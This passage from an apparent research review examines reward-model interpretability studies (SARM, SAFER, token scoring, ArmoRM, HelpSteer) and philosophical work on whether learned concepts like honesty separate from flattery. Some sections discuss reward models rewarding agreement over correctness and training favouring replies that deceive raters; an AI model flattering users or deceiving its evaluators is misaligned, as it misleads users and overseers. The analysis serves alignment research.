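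| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | A description of services that steal credit card details |

The signs are what one would hope for, but the labels are less precise than they look. An offer to answer more questions is a courtesy and has nothing to do with ethics. Such courtesies tend to come at the end of a reply, where SARM takes its activations, so a polite ending might earn reward that is labeled as ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that the autoencoder's training does not guarantee features that match human concepts.

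One experiment tested whether changing a feature's weight has a selective effect. It multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe replies by a constant and rescored the replies in RewardBench 2. Scores for good replies to safety prompts rose clearly, while all other scores hardly changed as a group. The scoring formula already implies that the feature affects the score, so the experiment's new information is where the feature is active. The comparison group also combines bad replies to safety prompts with replies to all other prompts. Bad safety replies make up at most about a fifth of that group, so a rise in their scores, which would matter most, could easily go unnoticed.

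SARM's design doesn't reduce its accuracy. The larger version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model almost twice its size. The score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained encoder. The trained features therefore help, but most of the performance doesn't depend on them, and a good score isn't evidence that the labels are right.

Another of their experiments bears on honesty. Using a smaller Llama model with 28 layers, they attached the encoder at different depths:

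| Encoder attached at | Safety | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 43.8 | 37.3 |
| Layer 10 | 82.9 | 49.9 |
| Layer 14 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| Layer 21 | 87.3 | 58.6 |
| Layer 28 | 85.5 | 57.7 |

Safety scores were close to their best by layer 10, while factuality scores were far lower at every depth from there on. Guessing would score 25. A deeper encoder also leaves more layers to train, so depth isn't the only thing that changes. Still, these models seem to recognise dangerous replies much more easily than false ones, and success in finding safety features may not carry over to honesty.

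### SAFER and the search for safety features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, leave the reward model as it is and examine it afterwards. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations three-quarters of the way through each network. To find the features that matter for safety, they add up each feature's strength over all the preferred replies (P) and all the rejected ones (R) and compute

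s = (P − R) / (P + R + C)

C is the average of P + R over all features, and it stops a rarely active feature from getting an extreme value. If P = 400, R = 100 and C = 100, then s = 0.5. GPT-4o read the texts behind the features with the largest values, positive or negative, and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features rated 5.

Here too, a label can mislead about what a feature does. The top feature has s = 0.59, so it is more active in preferred replies, yet GPT-4o labels it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Perhaps it responds to refusals that name the harm. The paper lists another feature as unsafe, though it responds to text about avoiding violence and showing respect. One of its examples is a rejected reply that refuses to give tips on backstabbing in the video game *Dark Souls*. An auditor with only the labels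 would get the direction of both features wrong.

The stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to find the pairs in which the preferred reply looked safest relative to the rejected one. They swapped the labels of 5% of the pairs, trained a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench. These are the results for the 3B model:

| Pairs with swapped labels | Safety | Chat |
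|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Chosen at random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by the gap in reward | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Chosen by the safety features | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The safety features identified the pairs that teach the reward model safety and little else. Swapping 5% of the pairs, chosen using these features, lowered the 1B model's safety score to 71.8. When GPT-4o-mini chose the pairs by reading them, the score barely changed, at 91.9. The features therefore seem to contain information about what the reward model learns from, beyond what a reader would notice in the text.

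Removing the pairs that scored lowest on the features helped less, raising safety in the 3B model from 94.9 to 96.5 at best. Swapping a few labels at random in the 1B model also raised safety by about a point, so gains of this size are not far above the noise.

In a test on the reward model itself, Shi and colleagues made one feature for refusing harmful requests five times as strong. The scores of preferred replies rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat pairs. They call the test preliminary and report the result for only one rejected reply, whose score did not change.

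These results show that a reward model can treat safety and general chat quality separately. But they come from comparing very different prompts, and a model can separate safety from chat by recognising a harmful request, such as one asking how to commit fraud. That would not help it separate honesty from flattery, which compete within a reply to the same prompt. Shi and colleagues leave open whether their method works for anything besides safety.

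### The best and worst words

A researcher can study a reward model without looking inside it by scoring every possible one-token answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten public reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked about the greatest thing ever, a question that the later study of inherited values also used. They scored about 128,000 tokens for each model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each model based on Gemma.

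Two reward models from one developer gave very different scores. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to some words for Black or gay people.

To compare the models with people, the team used a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices about 7,530 things. The average Kendall correlation between a reward model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, meaning the two rankings put about 64% of pairs in the same order. Reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. "Black people" ranked around 203rd among the visitors but 6,591st on average among the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear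 disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training replies, so the models learn to score the names themselves lower. The team did not check the training data for this pattern. If the explanation is right, this is a case of substitution, in which the models penalize association with harmful text rather than harm itself.

The scores also reflect more than how good a thing is. Many tokens scored badly as answers for both "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", and a few, including "depends" and the invented word "sonder", scored well on both. If the scores measured only goodness, one ranking would be the reverse of the other. Common words also tended to outscore rare ones. This held in eight of the ten models for the worst thing, but only two for the best, after an adjustment for how positive or negative each word is. Word frequency should not affect a measure of value, but it matters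 a great deal when a language model predicts text.

### What pretraining contributes

That bias towards common words suggests that reward models retain something from the language models they start as. The experiments on inherited values mentioned earlier, in which identical comparisons produced different reward models, also support this. Christian and colleagues traced the difference further back by comparing the language models directly.

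Their method turns the formula for optimisation around. If training multiplies a reply's probability by e^(β × reward), the reward can be recovered, up to a constant, from the probabilities before and after:

reward = (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability)

It is possible to calculate the reward that would have trained Gemma into Llama, even though no one did that training. The raw formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a token, which gives huge values to junk tokens that neither model would write. The researchers therefore multiply the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. A token whose probability is 0.1 in Gemma and 0.4 in Llama then scores 0.35, while one that goes from a billionth to a millionth scores almost nothing, although its probability has grown far more in relative terms.

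For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token for turning Gemma into Llama, and "Love" was the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The same leanings appeared in the ten public reward models when the researchers scored standard lists of words about individual achievement and about relationships.

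Preference training changes these values. In the researchers' own runs, it raised the Gemma-based reward model's scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for "families" and "compromises". But two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method is designed to preserve the original model's abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

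A reward model's value concepts therefore seem to come largely from the text its language model learned from, and the preference comparisons then change how much each one counts. SARM fits this account because its encoder learned features from web text before any preference training, and those features were still useful for scoring replies. The account is less certain for honesty and flattery. Comparisons contain many true, false and flattering replies, so training could reshape those concepts much more than a leaning towards love or freedom. Christian and colleagues studied scores and probabilities, so their results don't show how a reward model stores the values it inherits.

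### When "good" means "finished"

Features that separate good replies from bad ones may reflect a simple confound, such as whether a solution is complete. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,000 worked solutions with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards. Llama is a language model, not a reward model, but the method of contrasting good and bad text resembles SAFER's.

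The silhouette score measures how well the two classes separate. It is near 1 when examples lie much closer to their own class than to the other, and near 0 when the classes overlap. The score was 0.005 across all 16,384 features, but 0.79 when the examples were mapped using only the features that distinguished the classes. A reader who saw only the second score might conclude that the model has a clear internal representation of good reasoning.

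Nagilla and colleagues conclude from their controls that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete, and that the 0.79 comes from fitting and selecting features on the same examples. A simple classifier that used the words of the solutions and no activations reached an AUC of about 0.84. Three features of form reached 0.70: the length, whether the reasoning section had a proper end, and whether there was a boxed final answer. About 99% of the good solutions had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate good solutions from bad ones, even after the same kind of selection.

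"Mostly" may be too strong. The word classifier still reached 0.83 without the cues about answers and structure, so something else in the wording also distinguishes the classes. The 0.70 has a wide margin of error (±0.20). Whatever the exact share, if the words alone are enough to sort the examples, features that sort them are weak evidence of anything beyond wording.

### Testing a feature called "honesty"

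The same mistake is easy to make with honesty. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from a few features of Gemma 2 9B. Of its ten main features for TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, four concern judging whether a statement is correct, but the ten also include "Negation or disagreement" and a feature for joking. The truthful answer on this quiz usually contradicts something people believe, so a feature for disagreement would look like a feature for truth. If a bread seller had worked out the margin correctly, the disagreement feature would favour a reply that wrongly contradicted them.

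A convincing test of whether a feature represents honesty would use examples that played no part in finding or naming the feature, and that vary honesty independently of agreement, praise and politeness. It would also need the model's answers to neutral versions of the questions. The feature should track honesty in every combination, and do so better than a classifier that uses only the words. Strengthening the feature in the reward model should widen the reward gap between honest and dishonest replies, without changing the gap between flattering and plain replies that are equally honest. Strengthening a random feature by the same amount should change neither gap.

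The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of checks. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tests whether the features it finds in language models track sycophancy or only something like politeness. It compares them with random features on seven characteristics of sycophancy, including politeness and positive sentiment. Features that tracked only politeness could still beat random features on the politeness characteristic.

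None of these studies compares how a reward model represents honesty and flattery. SARM's published features concern mathematics, advice, ethics and crime. SAFER is about safety, and the token studies score isolated words. Nadaf's software comes closest because it includes a direction for agreement and a few test cases for sycophancy. However, Nadaf describes the built-in cases as diagnostic rather than statistical.

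The missing experiment would take fairly little work. Vennemeyer and colleagues already have simple sums and factual claims in which agreement and correctness vary independently, and several reward models are public. A researcher could find the agreement and correctness directions in one of these models, add each to the activations and measure how the score changes. If adding the agreement direction raised the score of "The margin is 43%" as much as that of "The margin is 30%", while a probe still distinguished the two figures perfectly, the reward model would be representing correctness separately but still rewarding agreement. A developer could then try to correct the weights in w before retraining the whole network.

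## How learned value concepts compare with human ones

A reward model could represent honesty and flattery along separate directions and still classify replies differently than people do. Its "honesty" direction might exclude a tactful answer that people call honest, or include a blunt one that they call a lie. How closely learned values match human ones depends partly on what makes the human values distinct from one another.

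### Thin and thick concepts

Philosophers divide evaluative words into thin and thick. Thin words such as "good", "right" and "better" praise or criticise something but hardly describe it, while thick words both evaluate and describe. Väyrynen (2016), in the encyclopedia article *Thick Ethical Concepts*, gives "kind", "courageous", "tactful", "selfish" and "cruel" as examples, and "honest" and "obsequious" are also thick. Calling a reply obsequious criticises it for fawning on someone, so the word can't apply to a bad train timetable, which doesn't fawn on anyone.

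Raters usually make a thin judgment about which reply is better, and a reward model's score is thin in the same way. Developers who want more put thick terms, such as "honest" or "kind", in a rubric that a judge then has to apply.

How hard it is to learn a thick concept such as honesty depends partly on how the concept relates evaluation to description, which Väyrynen calls the combination question. If the two are separable, "honest" means roughly "says what one believes and misleads nobody", plus approval. A learner could pick up the description from labelled examples and add the approval as a positive weight. But some philosophers doubt that anyone can state the description on its own. On their view, a person has to understand why kindness matters to recognise a driving instructor's harsh warning as kind. A learner that had learned only what earlier kind remarks had in common would probably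 fail to recognise the warning as kind.

### Whether honesty and kindness fit on one scale

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value different goods in different ways, not just to different degrees. A baker may respect a supplier's honesty and enjoy the supplier's cheese, but asking how much cheese the honesty is worth would seem to misunderstand honesty. Cho and colleagues start from Anderson's claim. In their version, people recognise that what makes a deed good differs from what makes a meal or a sentence good. They found that some language models mix moral worth with price and grammar.

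Still, people do compare distinct values. Someone deciding whether to tell a nervous friend the truth weighs honesty against kindness. If a person can rank every pair in a finite set of options, and the rankings never run in a circle, then numbers exist that put the options in the same order. Those numbers don't turn honesty and kindness into one thing, because a person can decide that a little less kindness is worth a lot more honesty and still know what they gave up. So using a single score to rank options isn't necessarily a mistake.

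Using a single proxy assumes that people can rank every pair of replies or judge them equal. Suppose people compare a candid reply with a gentle one and find neither better. The writer then adds a useful figure to the candid reply, which clearly improves it. Many people would still find neither better, though the improvement should have put the candid reply ahead if the two had been exactly equal at the start.

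The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit this pattern. If raters choose the improved reply over the original 88% of the time, its score is 2 points higher. If they split evenly between the original and the gentle reply, those two scores are equal. The model then predicts that the improved reply will also beat the gentle one 88% of the time, so no set of scores fits if it wins only 55%. A defender of the single scale can answer that the replies do have exact values and people are just less reliable when they compare unlike things, and votes alone can't show whether that is true.

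The question of merging doesn't depend on whether an exact exchange rate exists between honesty and kindness, because both sides of that debate accept that people can tell the two apart. To match people in this respect, a learner has to keep its judgement of honesty steady when only kindness changes, and apply "honest" to new cases as people would.

### A raw loaf and four kind replies

A guest eats a slice of a friend's first loaf, which is raw in the middle. The friend asks how it was. Here are four possible replies, all of them warm:

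| Reply | True? | Does the guest believe it? | Does the guest mean to mislead? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The crust is lovely, and the middle needs ten more minutes." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "It's perfect." | No | No | Yes | No |
| "It's perfect," from a guest whose slice came from the well-baked end | No | Yes | No | Yes, but mistaken |
| "There isn't a crumb left on my plate," from a guest who fed the slice to the dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

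A learner that equated honesty with saying true things would misjudge the last two replies, and one that equated it with saying what the speaker believes would still misjudge the last. To judge all four correctly, a learner would have to consider whether the speaker intends to mislead, and even that depends on the speaker's role. An actor who says "I baked this myself" on stage is not lying, because the audience knows that the words belong to a character. People judge such cases without much trouble, even unfamiliar ones.

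A learner trained on labelled examples of honesty may rely on something simpler than the speaker's intention and belief, such as wording. If most of the honest replies it saw were critical and most of the dishonest ones were full of praise, it could learn to treat criticism as honesty. It would then mark down a truthful reply that opens with a compliment, and rate an envious guest as honest for calling an excellent loaf inedible. Intention and belief are harder to observe than wording, and it is hard to say what either would be in a language model. The definition of honesty used so far therefore compares a model's reply with its answer to a neutral question.

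People care about far more than they ever demonstrate, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

Passing a quiz on honesty wouldn't show that a language model understands the concept as people do. A person who can define "lie" and sort a dozen textbook examples will usually handle harder cases too, because people who misunderstand a concept tend to do so in familiar ways. Exams rely on this. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a test designed for people is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in similar ways. Otherwise, a high score may give only an illusion of understanding.

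### Ten values and one measure of similarity

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a learner picks up human values more easily if its similarity judgments match people's. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". Two hundred people rated the similarity of pairs of actions from 0 to 100, so that each of the 1,225 possible pairs had more than 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated the actions for ten values, with 20 people for each value. Each person rated only one value, which prevented a halo effect, where someone's rating for honesty, for example, influences their rating for compassion.

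The researchers obtained similarities for the same pairs from about 20 language models, mostly by measuring the distance between the models' internal representations of the two descriptions, though they prompted the GPT models for a number. They measured each model's alignment with people as the rank correlation between its 1,225 similarities and the human ones. GPT-4 had the highest correlation, at 0.396, and the lowest was 0.063. These correlations are low, although a second group of people wouldn't match the first perfectly either.

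Each set of similarities then went to a simple learning program, which used them to guess the value of actions it hadn't tried. Suppose the program has learned that stealing a quarter scores 10 and paying for coffee scores 70, and now considers "Refuse to pay a taxi after it gives you a ride to work". If it treats the refusal as 80% like the theft and 20% like the coffee, a simple weighted average gives

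0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22

If it goes by the word "pay" and reverses the weights, the estimate is 58, and refusing to pay looks acceptable. (The scores and weights are invented, and the real formula is more complicated.)

In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions and received the action's average human rating, with some noise, as its reward. It could try only 25 of the 50 actions. The researchers then stopped the learning and had the program choose among the other 25. They counted an action as bad if its rating was below 50. The table shows how alignment with people correlated with the average reward and with the number of bad actions. If alignment helps, the first correlation is positive and the second is negative.

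| Value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.075 | −0.122 | 0.405 | −0.293 |
| Morality | 0.360 | 0.139 | 0.631 | −0.691 |
| Compassion | 0.326 | 0.132 | 0.533 | −0.564 |
| Fairness | 0.150 | −0.180 | 0.353 | −0.340 |
| Integrity | 0.230 | 0.218 | 0.610 | −0.506 |
| Loyalty | 0.350 | 0.095 | 0.598 | −0.561 |
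| Social status | 0.131 | −0.188 | 0.550 | −0.662 |
| Popularity | 0.235 | −0.204 | 0.453 | −0.577 |
| Enjoyability | 0.311 | −0.151 | 0.225 | −0.222 |
| Difficulty | 0.130 | −0.174 | −0.241 | 0.222 |

Human-like similarities clearly helped the program with new actions for every value except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty differs because it depends so much on who performs the action. Honesty had the smallest benefit of the ten values during learning, but a reasonable one on new actions. That benefit rose to 0.601 when the researchers measured alignment only between the actions the program had tried and those it hadn't. They had predicted this from their mathematical analysis, because the program uses those similarities to apply what it has learned to new actions.

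The results are weaker for safe exploration, which means avoiding harmful actions while still learning. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, programs with more human-like similarities took more bad actions during learning. Wynn and colleagues reply that the extra bad actions were rated just under 50 and that severely bad actions became rarer. That is a fair defence, since a count of bad actions treats a rating of 49 like a rating of 1, but the main measure of safety still did not support the claim for these four values.

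Some other difference between the models could explain correlations across them. The researchers therefore moved each model's similarities gradually towards the human ones, and performance improved for every model. To check that human similarities don't help with everything, they also tested a reward equal to the number of characters in the description. A program that compared descriptions by length learned better on this task than one with human similarities, averaging 80.4 against 70.2.

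When nine large language models chose the actions themselves, most averaged less than one bad action, so they had little room to improve. Alignment with people still correlated with reward, but the correlation was only 0.10. The human data came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and every action was adapted from one set of examples about justice.

The study's main limitation on the question of merging is that it used one set of similarity ratings for all ten values. People rated how alike two actions were overall, rather than how alike they were in honesty or kindness. A program that grouped decent acts together and nasty acts together would do fairly well at honesty, fairness and integrity alike, as long as honest acts are usually decent in other ways. The study shows that human-like similarities help a learner acquire each value, but not that the learner could keep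 honesty apart from compassion when they conflict. None of the 50 actions is a comforting lie or an unwelcome truth, and adding a few dozen of these would be an easy way to test this.

### Birds, furniture and compression

People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and a self-serving lie about money is presumably a more typical lie than "It's perfect." In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models share these distinctions. They used 1,049 items in 34 everyday categories, such as furniture and fruit, from 1970s experiments in which people rated how typical each item was.

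Researchers took the embedding of each item, the list of numbers that represents it inside a model, from more than 40 models. They used the k-means algorithm to group the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The scores averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size.

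People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model whose embeddings reflected human judgements should place "robin" closer to "bird" than it places "penguin". The rank correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. Layers that separated the categories best tended to match these ratings less well.

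Shani and colleagues explain the difference by compression. They score any way of grouping items with

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. It is 1 bit for eight items in two groups of four, and 3 bits if each of the eight has its own group. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. The constant β, which the researchers set to 1, determines how much distortion counts towards L. L is low when groups are compact and complexity is low. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tried. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories because these support flexible reasoning.

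This conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The k-means algorithm looks for the groups with the lowest distortion, so its clusters have an advantage on that half of the formula. Human categories have no coordinates, so calculating their distortion requires embeddings from a model. In those embeddings, k-means would be expected to score better even if people compressed information very well by their own standards. The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it also relies on embeddings, and a model might give sensible answers if asked directly how typical a penguin is.

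Shani and colleagues found no link between L and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and took this as a sign that efficient compression doesn't make a model capable. But a later paper, *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), reports that how close a model comes to optimal compression does predict its benchmark results. Both findings could be right, because L measures how a model groups things like fruit and furniture, while the later paper measures how well a model compresses its training text for predicting what comes next.

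None of these categories is a value, though there is some reason to think that findings about objects extend to abstract concepts. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that the same features of a model predicted its agreement with people about both everyday objects and emotions. But agreement may be much worse for abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of association that people and 21 models used for abstract concepts. The best model's correlation with people averaged about 0.37, against an estimated ceiling of about 0.97 based on how well people agree with each other. Larger models were not reliably closer. The models shared a pattern with one another, which makes it harder to attribute the mismatch to one company's training.

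### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will learn to use similar concepts, according to *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his research programme. The idea is that certain summaries of the world are useful to anyone who wants to predict it. If honesty is one of them, a language model would acquire the concept just by learning to predict text, and developers would only have to find it in the model.

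Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's concepts must translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things they can observe, but they may explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities they infer and don't observe. Take two distant portions of a gas, with temperature as Alice's latent variable. It meets two conditions:

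- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the temperature, the state of one portion gives her no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** she can work out the temperature from either portion alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that meets the mediation condition. Each portion reveals the temperature, so the two portions share it, and Bob's variable has to carry everything they share. Conversely, Alice's variable is guaranteed to translate only if she can recover it from each portion alone, because Bob could use the complete state of either portion as his variable. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

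Suppose that some speakers tell the truth 95% of the time and others 60%, and that Alice checks 100 statements a speaker made to friends and 100 made to the tax office. She can tell from either batch which kind of speaker it is, since about 95 or about 60 of the statements will be true. Once she knows the kind, she can learn nothing more about one batch from the other. "Honest speaker" is then very nearly a natural latent. But if some people are truthful with friends and cheat on their taxes, Alice can no longer tell from their remarks to friends whether they are honest in general. Redundancy then fails, and nothing guarantees that Bob's concepts will translate into Alice's.

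So the theorem gives no general assurance about human values. It seems more likely to apply to the things people care about, such as other people, injuries and promises, than to the values themselves. The line between honesty and rudeness depends partly on manners, which differ between societies that live in the same physical world. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the work on natural latents for having too few worked examples and too little rigor in connecting the mathematics to them.

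Wentworth and Lorell cite three pieces of evidence that concepts converge: babies learn words from a handful of examples, researchers find human concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can merge separate networks successfully. The clusters that Shani and colleagues found also fit this view, especially since simple word embeddings from the early 2010s agreed with human categories about as well as recent models do. But language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up human categories even if the world didn't favour them. The weak typicality correlations and the results of *The Grounding Gap* also count against a close match. On present evidence, the hypothesis that concepts converge looks reasonable for coarse categories of objects but unproven for honesty.

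### The pointers problem

Even if a model had exactly the human concept of honesty, its training objective might refer to something else. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values concern latent variables. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and an unhappy person may smile. But an AI that learns from people's judgements learns from their estimates of these variables.

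In one example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A mass killing in one world doesn't appear in the pictures, so people rank that world as high as a peaceful one. When the pictures include mass graves, mostly from news reports, people rank the world low. The AI concludes that people want to keep killings out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead wouldn't solve the problem, because they would have to foresee what each action leads to. Some concepts may also not refer to anything. For example, a person can care about the happiness of ghosts, and it is unclear what an AI should do about that.

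The same thing can happen with honesty in preference data. Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains an honest reply and a dishonest one, and raters choose whichever they believe is honest, but skilful deception fools them in 50 pairs. A score based on actual honesty agrees with 950 of the labels, while one based on what raters would believe agrees with all 1,000. Training therefore favours the score based on belief, even if the model represents both actual and apparent honesty perfectly. In the earlier example with two weights, helpfulness and flattery fit the data equally well. Here apparent honesty fits better than actual honesty, so more labels from the same raters would only strengthen the error.

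The comparisons with human concepts provide little evidence about whether learned objectives merge distinct human values into one proxy. Shani and colleagues examined embeddings, which have no objective attached. Wynn and colleagues used the average human rating as the objective, but raters could see all the relevant facts in a description such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", so apparent and actual honesty hardly differed.

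A direct test would need replies with errors that people miss. Researchers could plant an error in a long sales forecast for the bread business, confirm that most raters miss it, and train a reward model on the raters' choices. They could then use a probe to check whether the model's activations represent the error. If the activations represent it but the reward score doesn't fall, the model has a concept of accuracy, but its objective depends on what raters notice.

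## Whether scoring values separately keeps them apart

If values merge only because a reward model has to return one number, a model that returns several numbers should keep them apart. The reply "The margin is 43%" could get a low score for correctness and a high one for agreement, and a developer could then ignore the agreement score or penalise it. Researchers have built such models, so this prediction can be tested.

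### One network with many heads

A multi-attribute reward model has one shared network and a separate list of weights, called a head, for each attribute. If h is the list of activations and w_k the weights for attribute k,

score for attribute k = w_k · h

Training moves each score towards the grade that people or LLM judges gave for that attribute, usually by minimising the squared error. Ranking replies still requires a single number, so a further rule combines the scores.

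*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B with 19 heads for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The team started from an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, froze its network and fitted only the heads, so each head is a linear probe. A head can measure honesty only if the network, which was trained on overall preferences, already represents honesty along some direction.

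The combination rule is a second, smaller network called a gate. It reads the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. It can give safety a large weight for a question about explosives and a small one for a margin calculation. But the team trained the gate on ordinary preference pairs, so the weights still depend on raters' overall choices. If those raters liked flattery, the gate can learn to favour whichever attributes correlate with it.

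Most of the 19 scores also rose with verbosity. The gate can't use negative weights to cancel this, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others. They choose each multiple so that the remaining correlation with verbosity is zero across a reference dataset. For example, if correctness and verbosity scores both have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6, the multiple is 0.6. To remove flattery this way, a developer would first need a head that measures it.

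On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its network. The frozen network evidently held useful information that its single score did not reflect. But the new heads and the gate were also trained on a lot of extra data, so the gain can't be credited to separate scoring alone.

RM-Bench is closer to a crossed test than RewardBench, which measures average performance. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ArmoRM gets 50.1% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong reply has the more elaborate style. That is chance level, despite ArmoRM's correction for verbosity. Seven models that the paper classes as single-score ranged from 44.0% to 53.0%.

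### Why two heads can return the same score

One way to check whether heads differ is to compare their directions. Nadaf's software does this for ArmoRM, labeling two heads aligned if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 and orthogonal if it is within 0.2 of zero. But orthogonal heads can still produce correlated scores. If two activations correlate at 0.9 across replies, and one head uses only the first while the other uses only the second, the heads are at right angles but their scores correlate at 0.9.

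The labels matter more than the use of separate heads. When two heads use the same activations and minimise squared error, the difference between them is the head that would best predict the difference between their labels. If every user in the training data is right, the grades for agreement with the user and for correctness are identical, so the two heads give every reply the same score. When a user then wrongly says 43%, one of the heads will score the reply incorrectly.

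Nearly identical labels cause nearly the same problem. Scale the helpfulness and correctness grades to a variance of 1, and let them correlate at 0.943, as in HelpSteer2. The difference between the grades has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.943) = 0.114. If the heads explain a share R² of the variation in each grade, and a share q of the variation in the difference,

correlation between the two scores = 1 − (0.114 × q) / (2 × R²)

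With R² = 0.6 and q = 0.6, the scores correlate at 0.943, just as the grades do. But much of the difference between two such similar grades is probably noise, which no head can predict. The scores' correlation rises to 0.98 with q = 0.2 and to 1 with q = 0. Scores from separate heads can therefore correlate more strongly than the grades the heads learned from.

### The HelpSteer ablation of 2023

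In an early experiment reported in *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B to write replies that match requested grades, rather than training a policy on a reward. They then requested the top grade for each of the five HelpSteer attributes. To see what each attribute contributed, they retrained the model without it.

| Attribute left out | Helpfulness (MT Bench, out of 10) | TruthfulQA | Reading level (US school grade) | Average length (characters) |
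|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 8.33 | 1,022 |

Leaving helpfulness out of training raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.561 to 0.575. Wang and colleagues infer that correctness can improve when training doesn't explicitly target helpfulness. That inference is doubtful because the change is small, the paper gives no margin of error, and leaving out correctness lowered the score less than leaving out coherence, complexity or verbosity did. TruthfulQA was therefore not a clean measure of the correctness attribute.

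The results were better for the style attributes. Leaving out complexity gave the lowest reading level, and leaving out verbosity gave the shortest replies. Grades for these two attributes had also correlated least with helpfulness. All of these figures are averages, and the experiment had no crossed cases.

### Training on comparisons and attributes together

Comparisons are plentiful but attribute grades are expensive, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues train two kinds of head together on one shared network. One head predicts an overall score and learns from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss. The others predict attribute scores and learn from grades through squared error. Both losses update the shared network, unlike in ArmoRM.

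The theory behind this assumes that attributes and overall preference go together. More exactly, the covariances between the attribute scores and the overall score must add up to zero or more. Under that and some technical conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove that

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

where c and ε are constants that don't depend on the reply. This is a guarantee about the average. If c = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, a reply with an overall score of 4 needs an average of at least 1.8, and it could reach that with 3 on four attributes and −3 on correctness. The assumption is reasonable for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. For honesty and flattery it sidesteps the difficult cases, which are the ones where a preferred reply is worse on an attribute that matters.

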